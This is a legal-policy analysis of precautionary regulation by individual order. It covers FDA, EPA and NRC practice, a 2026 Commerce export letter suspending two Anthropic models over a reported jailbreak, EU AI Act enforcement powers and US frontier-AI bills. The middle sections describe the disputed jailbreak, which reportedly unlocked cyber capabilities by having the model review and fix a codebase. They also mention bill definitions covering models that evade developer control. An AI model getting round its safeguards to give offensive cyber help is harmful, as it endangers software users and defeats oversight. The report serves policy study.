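The Court issued its judgment on May 5, 2025. On April 21, it had vacated a ruling against the FDA in a case brought by another manufacturer, SWT Global Supply, and ordered reconsideration in light of *Wages* (Supreme Court docket *No. 24-474*). Two months after that order, in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.*, the Court held that retailers who would have sold a refused product may also challenge the refusal. Manufacturers based elsewhere can therefore join with a retailer in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi and bring the case in the Fifth Circuit, the court most receptive to the product-standard argument.

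After *Wages*, an agency that wants to keep its options open under scientific uncertainty has a legal reason to tell applicants less. The FDA's guidance survived largely because it was so heavily qualified that later refusals did not clearly contradict it. If the FDA had stated plainly that one short study would be enough, applicants would have known what to do, and the agency would have had to justify any stricter demand.

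### Speed, predictability and survival in court

| | Reactor orders after Fukushima | Section 5(e) chemical orders | E-cigarette denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the individual decision | One year after the accident | Nominally 90 to 180 days after the company's notice | About a year after the application deadline |
| General rule | Seven and a half years after the orders | About a year from proposal to final rule for the 2018 batch | None on e-cigarette flavors |
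| What the next applicant knows | The orders' detailed requirements, later a regulation | Which uses require notice | The FDA's reasons for earlier refusals |
| In court | Little resistance from owners | Mostly negotiated, but the Fifth Circuit set aside the Inhance orders | The Supreme Court rejected the main claim of changed demands and left the rulemaking question open |

The NRC's one-year turnaround is the most impressive of the three because the agency had to work out technical requirements for the whole industry. It could move quickly because it already licensed every plant and the owners had proposed much of the solution. The EPA's nominal period is shorter, but companies often agree to suspend it while they negotiate or gather data. The FDA began refusing applications about a year after the deadline, but the products had been on sale for years by then. Its delay worked against caution,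 since teenagers could buy flavored e-cigarettes while the agency decided how much evidence to demand.

Chemical makers get the most useful notice. A company that wants to make an existing chemical can check whether a significant new use rule covers it and which activities need review. It cannot know what the EPA will decide, but it can avoid review by staying within the listed restrictions. A new e-cigarette manufacturer has no equivalent list and must infer from earlier refusals what kind of study would satisfy the FDA. Those refusals make the agency's reasoning fairly clear, so the next applicant has less cause to claim surprise than Triton had.

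None of the agencies lost in court solely because it proceeded by order. The Atomic Energy Commission departed from its own definition at Peach Bottom, and the EPA stretched the word "new" to cover an old process. *Loper Bright* makes such errors harder to defend, at least when they concern a statute. The product-standard argument against the FDA does attack the use of individual decisions directly, but it depends on the tobacco statute's rulemaking requirement. The NRC faces no such obstacle when it orders safety equipment for reactors.

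The FDA's experience with rulemaking also shows why an agency might prefer individual decisions. In 2022 the FDA proposed product standards that would have banned menthol cigarettes and flavored cigars. It took comments and sent the final versions to the White House for review, but the government withdrew them in January 2025.

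## The June 2026 export-license order on two AI models

Statutes require tobacco companies, chemical makers and reactor owners to get permission in advance. In June 2026 no federal statute required permission to release an AI model, so the Commerce Department used its power over exports to restrict two models. Its letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covered only foreign users, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the last controls 18 days later.

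### Release, shutdown and return

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for releasing powerful AI models. According to S&P Global (2026), a developer could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cybersecurity capabilities.

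A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a smaller group. National Law Review explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos. Fable's safeguards were meant to block its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before the release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

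The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" until further notice before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for all of them.

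Lutnick cited the danger that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not give the facts behind this fear. The same day, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

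Company staff and officials then met almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate.

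Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. In his announcement, Lutnick did not say what Anthropic had changed or what other developers would have to do to avoid a similar letter. By contrast, when the EPA negotiates restrictions on a new chemical, it writes them into an order that others can read.

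### The two legal grounds

In an is-informed letter, Commerce tells one company that it needs a license for specified exports. The letter takes effect immediately, and Commerce does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before announcing a broader public restriction. The Anthropic order took the same form but was unusually broad, since it covered every foreign national anywhere.

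According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, Lutnick cited two grounds. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. An interagency process that includes public notice and comment first identifies these technologies. Commerce then controls them, and it may use interim controls, such as informing a person that a license is required. Congress thus had letters of this kind in mind, but for technologies already identified through that process.

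In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass that process. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said that is-informed letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

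His answer works better for the other ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which has no identification process. It lets BIS require a license for specific exports by notifying the exporter of an "unacceptable risk" that the items will reach military intelligence services in certain countries or be put to their uses. The difficulty is the order's scope, since a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries does not obviously support restricting a software engineer in Toronto. Commerce could reply that a foreign spy can open an account from anywhere, so a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

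### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds apply only if someone exports, reexports or transfers a controlled item. Under the regulations, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick did not identify that item or say whether he was controlling the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or something broader.

The weights are the easiest case. Someone who has them can run the model, so giving them to a foreign engineer looks like an ordinary transfer of technology. If the engineer works in the United States, Commerce calls the transfer a deemed export and treats it as an export to the engineer's own country. But a customer who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

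The department had long held that remote use of software is not an export. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which industry has relied on and which were still on its website in June. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release of it, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. In January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

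One of two arguments that could help the government relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model's ability, access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard essay counters this argument with a comparison to compiled software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign person the program as a deemed export.

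The other argument, which Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that a model's answer could itself count as technology if it contained information necessary for developing a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This argument is more promising because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would cover only dangerous answers, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate them from ordinary ones. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

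### The exemption from the procedure act

If the FDA or the EPA had sent such a letter, the company could have asked a court to set it aside as arbitrary and capricious. Section 4821 of title 50 largely prevents such challenges to export controls. It exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5. Those sections contain the Administrative Procedure Act's definitions, its procedures for rules, hearings and licenses, and its provisions on judicial review. Congress has included similar exemptions in export statutes since 1949.

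Under the exemption, most of the law on choosing between rules and orders does not apply. A company cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that Commerce should have taken comments, that it abused its discretion by acting against one developer, or that it failed to consider an important fact. The principle of *Chenery I* predates the Act, but it is of little use to a company that cannot get a judge to review the decision.

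A company can still raise constitutional claims. It can also argue that the department went beyond its statute altogether, but this is very hard to prove because the company must point to a clear statutory prohibition that the department violated. Showing that the department's reading of the word "export" is doubtful may not be enough. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit considered such a claim from a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on its export blacklist, and refused to block the listing. The Supreme Court, in a 2025 case about nuclear waste, compared this kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass.

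This also weakens the effect of *Loper Bright*, which relied on a provision instructing courts to decide all questions of law. The export statute makes that provision inapplicable. A judge might still interpret "export" independently, because interpreting statutes is ordinary judicial work. But the government could argue that its reading only had to be plausible, and that Anthropic or its customers had to show an obvious error.

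The export statute requires a formal hearing before Commerce imposes a civil penalty. In theory, Anthropic could have kept the models running and contested the letter at that hearing. But doing so would have risked criminal prosecution, so the hearing offered little protection to a company deciding what to do on a Friday evening.

### The case for the order and the case against it

The government's main argument was that it had to act quickly, and a rulemaking would have taken months. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* quotes an export lawyer who describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials can stop the release first and settle the technical merits later. Attackers can use a publicly sold model like anyone else, and Commerce cannot retrieve exploit code once they have it. Secrecy also has a practical purpose, since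 a detailed public explanation could teach people the method that worried officials.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the evidence on the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and sent the letter only after the company refused. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He said such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of Commerce. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of Mythos and held it back from wide release, so officials had some reason to take a failure of the safeguards seriously.

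Anthropic disputed how serious the failure was. It described the method as narrow, essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It also said that government testers and outside organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities.

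Anthropic objected more broadly to the standard behind the order. It thinks no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If a single narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, it argued, the government would essentially have to stop every new release. The company supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted officials to use it through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

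More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic within two days. Their support is some evidence about whether defenders routinely do this kind of work, but it does not settle what the partner had demonstrated, because Anthropic and Sacks may have been describing different results.

Whether Anthropic's objection to the standard holds depends on what the standard was. If Commerce would act on any jailbreak, Anthropic was right that no model could pass. On Sacks's account, the trigger was a serious jailbreak combined with a refusal to fix it, which most developers could avoid by responding quickly. Lutnick's letter supports neither version. Anthropic also conceded that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, which makes its monitoring and its speed in shutting down attacks more important than pre-release test results.

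### How the letter would have fared under ordinary review

If Congress had left export controls under the Administrative Procedure Act, Commerce could quite easily have defended issuing an order instead of a rule. The problem was new, came to a head three days after the release, and depended on the details of one product. Justice Murphy gave similar reasons in 1947 for letting agencies decide case by case. The Act's exception for military and foreign affairs functions would probably have excused the department from notice and comment anyway. Fair notice would not have been a serious problem either, because Lutnick restricted future access and did not punish Anthropic for the three days before the letter.

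The statement of reasons was much weaker. Lutnick concluded that there was an unacceptable risk of diversion but did not explain why. A court applying *Chenery I* would have judged the letter on what the department said at the time and disregarded Sacks's account and Kessler's testimony. Commerce could have shown a judge classified material in private, but it would still have had to show that officials relied on that material on June 12. The court would probably have ordered the department to explain its decision properly, perhaps leaving the restriction in place meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit did for the reactor at Peach Bottom.

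Whether the evidence was enough would have depended on what was in the file. Under *Ethyl*, an agency acting on a precautionary phrase such as "unacceptable risk" does not need proof that harm will occur. Because courts defer so much to technical predictions, officials could probably have relied on test results showing that the jailbreak gave an attacker more help than existing models did. If they had only a partner's demonstration and had not compared Fable with its rivals, their evidence would have been close to the "hunches" that *Ethyl* ruled out.

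Another dispute between Anthropic and the government shows how a record requirement can let a court examine the basis for a decision. In February and March 2026, the president and the secretary of war designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and the government had to produce the administrative record behind the designation. The judge described that record as "slim" in the introduction to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the export case, Commerce withdrew the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, and the statute would have made it harder for a challenger to obtain such a record.

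Anthropic's claim to be heard before the letter took effect would have been only moderately strong. The Administrative Procedure Act requires very little for informal decisions. Due process requires more when the government singles out one company, but the Supreme Court held in 1908, in a Chicago case about spoiled poultry, that officials may seize dangerous goods first and face a lawsuit afterward. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's orders after Fukushima also took effect first, but owners could ask for a hearing and a suspension. Anthropic could apply for a license and negotiate, but the officials it negotiated with had already decided against it, and it had no neutral official to persuade. If Sacks was right that officials asked for a fix beforehand, the company had some chance to answer, although the House members asked whether it had received the factual basis for the concern.

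A court would also have looked closely at how Commerce treated other developers. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. An agency may start with one company, but it has to explain a difference in treatment when someone raises it. Commerce might have answered that only Anthropic had refused to fix a demonstrated flaw. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had blacklisted Anthropic, publicly celebrated the restriction, which encouraged suspicion that the real reason was political, but his comment is weak evidence of what Lutnick intended. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that Commerce had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release, so Commerce and Defense were treating the company differently.

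The government's earlier approval of Fable, if accurately reported, would also have mattered. In *Artegodan*, the European court required new scientific data before authorities could withdraw a drug they had already cleared. A newly discovered jailbreak could meet that test only if it revealed something the earlier testing had missed.

Commerce's failure to try a milder measure first might have been the hardest part of the order to defend. In *Reserve Mining*, uncertain evidence did not justify an overnight shutdown. Two weeks after the first letter, Commerce found that it could allow a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos. It could have started with that arrangement, or given the company several days to build a way to check nationality. Officials who believed attackers could already misuse Fable would say several days was too long, but their answer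 would again depend on evidence they had not disclosed.

### Lawsuits, other developers and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the export statute and that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency economic controls. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little to vacate. Courts sometimes continue with such cases if the agency could easily repeat its action, and Lutnick's reservation of power in the second letter would help Legion argue that Commerce could.

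Other developers changed their behavior without receiving a public order. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that developers are now aware of the bureau's power to restrict who can get a model.

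The Anthropic letter therefore influenced other companies, much as an agency's precedent does, but it gave them less guidance. A utility in Hawaii could read Decision 10620 and see when the commission would require burial, whereas an AI developer could see only that officials had been willing to act and had to guess at the threshold. The developer also could not be sure that it knew of every such case, because is-informed letters are private.

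Commerce issued a general rule in November 2026, but on a different subject. The interim final rule covers remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS 2026). A supplier needs a license to send such chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than a specified amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule was due to take effect on November 19, with comments open until January 19, 2027. The rule also lets BIS send is-informed letters about shipments that risk ending up in such data centers, so the department can still act case by case alongside the published threshold.

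The Biden administration added AI model weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the change. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule formally deleted the entry. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although he relied on other provisions. Mayer Brown had suggested that Commerce could instead publish a control in a temporary category for items not yet on the list, once it had identified the technical features that concerned it.

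The November rule also revives the question of whether remote access is an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing power is not subject to the export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Companies can now comment on the change as it applies to chips, but nobody could do so for AI models in June.

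## What AI laws and bills let officials do by individual order

The Commerce Department had to apply a statute about exports to two AI models. A law written for AI can settle in advance which standards officials must adopt by general rule, what they may order one developer to do, how much risk they must show, and whether an agency or a judge decides. The European Union has such a law, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models have applied since August 2026. The American versions were all still bills or drafts in early December.

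Prudent avoidance requires little evidence because it costs little. The best-developed American proposals also let officials stop a model altogether, which can cost its developer a great deal, and they require far stronger evidence for that step.

### European powers over a single model

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", including testing the models and reducing the risks. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also put a model into the class by individual decision if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

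The Commission may designate a general-purpose AI model as presenting systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* explains that the Commission has this power because a model may meet the requirements without anyone having known, or its provider may have failed to report it. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* begin with the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, and the computing power used. The Commission does not have to find that the model has harmed anyone or probably will.

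The computing threshold resembles California's 4 percent benchmark for power lines, because a company can do the calculation before it starts. The annex is more like Hawaii's burial statute, which lists the factors a commission must consider without giving their weights. A company just under the threshold knows what the Commission will look at but cannot be sure it will avoid designation. The Commission can update the criteria only through a delegated act, a form of general legislation.

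Doubt counts against a company whose model is above the threshold. The company may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, but under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission rejects the argument if the company has not substantiated it and cannot demonstrate the absence of such risks. In the Australian *Telstra* case, the burden moved to the developer only after someone had shown a serious threat, whereas here a large amount of computing power is enough to move it. A company whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. This roughly reverses *Artegodan*, where the authority needed new data before it could withdraw a license.

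Designation only imposes duties. RGPD's *Article 93* sets out the power to act against a model, under which the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask a provider to comply with its existing obligations. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. And it may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

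A "serious and substantiated concern" is close to the "reasonable medical concern" that satisfied the court in *Reserve Mining*. The Commission does not have to prove that harm is likely, but it must carry out an evaluation first. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

The phrase about serious concern applies only to the second item, so read literally the Commission could withdraw a model on weaker grounds than it needs to demand an extra safeguard. EU courts would probably not accept that, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law and a recall burdens a provider far more than a safeguard does. Providers also have procedural rights, which a recital reproduced in Springlex (2024) takes from the EU's regulation on product surveillance. Except in urgent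 cases, that regulation entitles a company to the reasons for a measure and at least ten working days to respond, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes in June.

Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and close the matter, according to a reproduction of *Article 93*. Lutnick's second letter mentioned commitments by Anthropic but did not explain them. Under the European procedure, a formal decision would at least record what the company had promised, although other developers could learn from it only if the Commission published the terms.

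Article 93 has applied since August 2, 2026 (*Article 93*). Four months is too short for "serious and substantiated concern" to have a settled meaning.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to rules

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

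Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the general standards through notice and comment. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which describe how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By the same deadline, the Under Secretary would also have to write rules for licensing the independent verification organizations that would check the largest developers, and criteria for when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new risk assessment.

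The duties increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years must publish a framework and comply with it. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months.

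The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds by rule but may not lower them. If a company learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the statute before officials could act on it. The same limit applies to emergency orders, because they cover only frontier models. The European Commission can designate a smaller model individually, so a poorly chosen threshold is less of a problem under its system.

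One power in the bill comes fairly close to prudent avoidance. The Under Secretary may at any time require one of the largest developers to obtain an extra assessment, if the Under Secretary considers it necessary to check earlier findings, see whether the company has made recommended corrections, or monitor a significant change in risk. The company pays for the assessment and keeps its product on the market. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous, much as OSHA could have ordered medical tests for workers exposed below its benzene limit.

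But the bill does much less to make a company act on what the study finds. The verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. A developer that fails to file a response faces penalties of up to $1 million a day, but one that files a refusal apparently does not, unless the refusal also breaks its own framework. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but this phrase is in a list of rules about licensing verifiers, so it probably does not refer to developers.

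Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model, praised the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The minimum requirements for frameworks could partly meet this request by requiring developers to fix any serious weakness that a verifier found. A developer that refused would then violate the framework. The Under Secretary would impose the precaution by rule, and the attorney general would enforce it company by company in court.

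### What "imminent catastrophic risk" means

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon, attacking computers without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

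The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so "imminent" describes the risk, not the deaths. A model that already gives useful help to weapon makers may present such a risk today, even if no attack is planned or ever occurs. Read this way, the test is much closer to *Ethyl*, where the threat of harm was enough, than the word "imminent" suggests.

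A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, because every catastrophic risk anyone can now identify is present. It could add that Congress called these emergency orders and gave them short expiry dates. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would choose between the readings without deferring to Commerce. The definition is fairly explicit, which favors the Secretary, but Fathom evidently read the bill more narrowly, and a judge might too. The sponsors could remove the doubt by stating how likely or how soon the harm must be.

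The bill also counts assistance with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and it excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. In June Anthropic defended Fable partly by saying that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. That defense would not fit the exclusion, because GPT-5.5 is itself a foundation model. Anthropic could still argue that help anyone can get from a rival's product is publicly available. If it won that argument, officials would find it harder to restrict a dangerous model once a similar one was on the market.

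The bill treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so verifiers have to weigh benefits, but the Secretary of Commerce does not. The Secretary could therefore stop a model whose benefits exceeded its risks if the risk was imminent, but could not stop a model that failed the verifiers' test if the risk was not imminent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Backfit Rule similarly distinguishes between adequate protection and anything beyond it.

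### From provisional order to court

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, or explain in writing that the danger leaves no time for these steps.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on June 1, the developer has until June 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by July 11 at the latest. The order lapses after 45 days, on July 16, or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with written findings and the main reasons for them. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on new findings.

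At the hearing, the developer may see everything the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for information that supports a reasonable belief. That is a lower standard than the more-likely-than-not showing the plurality called for in *Benzene*. The hearing officer works for the Secretary, so the developer still cannot make its case to a neutral official.

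The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington can then review the final order under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Under the bill, Commerce could have imposed the June restrictions as a provisional order, withdrawn them after the same 18 days, and never had to defend the evidence in court. It would still have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, list any corrective action that would remove it, and send Congress a copy within three days. The public might have learned less, because Commerce must publish final orders and decisions to rescind an order, but need not publish provisional orders when it issues them.

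To stop officials from going around these limits, the bill would make Section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

That protection depends on how officials describe their reasons. Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. If Commerce gave only that reason, without mentioning a catastrophe, it could argue that section 8 did not apply and that its export powers were unaffected. The developer could reply that the rule covers actions taken "in substantial part" on catastrophic grounds, but it would need evidence of officials' actual concerns. As written, the bill gives Commerce some reason to understate a danger.

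### A judge first, access before release, or a general pause

Anthropic's draft bill uses nearly the same figures for harm as the FRONTIER Act: an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The main difference is that under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, so the government would need to persuade someone outside the executive branch before the developer lost any business.

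This addresses Anthropic's complaint about June, when it could only negotiate with officials who had already decided. It would also suit any company that expected to be the target of an order, and the proposal comes from such a company. Requiring a judge's approval need not cause much delay when the evidence is strong, because judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day. A weak case would be harder to win, since judges hearing an emergency request have little time to learn the science, and the party with the burden of persuasion loses if they remain unsure. The legal standard also makes a difference. In *Reserve Mining*, the government had to convince judges too, but it could get an order without showing that the danger was imminent.

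Senate negotiators have drafted a measure that pairs a duty of care for developers with a power to block models. Because a duty of care is a broad standard, it would raise the question from the Oregon dentist's case of whether officials may decide what the standard requires when they accuse one company, or must first spell it out by rule. How precautionary the blocking power would be depends on what officials must show to use it. If they could block a model for breach of the duty, they might act long before any catastrophe was imminent.

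The AI Safety Board bill, which opponents blocked on September 29, would have provided for 45-day access to models before release. Such access is a modest precaution that gives officials time to look for a danger without first proving it exists, as the EPA's 90-day review does for new chemicals. But the EPA can also restrict a chemical for lack of information, and access alone gives officials no comparable power.

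The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. The House bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop all covered development until the department was fully staffed and had adopted safety rules, without requiring anyone to show that a particular system was dangerous. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a system that had used at least 10²⁵ operations, or release one they had not already released.

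In the table, the measures with the clearest terms run from the most precautionary to the least.

| Measure | Set by general rule | Ordered against one developer | Showing of risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Safety rules, before development resumes | Nothing needed, since the pause covers everyone | None | Congress, then a new department |
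| EU designation (in force) | Computing threshold and criteria | Placing a model in the systemic-risk class | Capabilities or impact, not harm | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act extra assessment (proposed) | Minimum requirements for assessments | A further study of one company | A need to check findings, corrections or changes in risk | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| EU Article 93 (in force) | Providers' basic duties | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | For safeguards, a serious and substantiated concern | European Commission |
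| FRONTIER Act emergency order (proposed) | Nothing further before an order | Suspension or restriction of a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders |

The rows are ordered by how little evidence each measure requires, but the measures also differ in the burden they impose. The pause requires the least proof, yet its burden puts it furthest from the Carnegie Mellon group's idea of prudent avoidance. It also resembles *Aluli* and *Marbet* on a larger scale, because companies would wait while the government wrote its rules, and a department that hired slowly would prolong the pause. Designation and the extra assessment are closer to prudent avoidance, though designation may bring substantial duties. Emergency orders impose a very large burden but also require a demanding showing, at least on the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

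None of the measures in the table lets officials impose an inexpensive safeguard on one model merely because nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. Article 93 comes closest, but it requires an evaluation that has raised serious concern. The FRONTIER Act provides a modest power to study a model and a drastic power to stop it, with little in between. The Secretary could order something mild, since an emergency order may be limited to certain users, uses or means of access, but would first need to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

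### Congress after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act was already moving slowly before the elections. In September, Obernolte hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November, and he said the parts of his wider AI package might reach the floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The package began in June as a 269-page draft, which Obernolte and Trahan split into 11 bills to suit the House committees. The full House had not yet voted on any of them.

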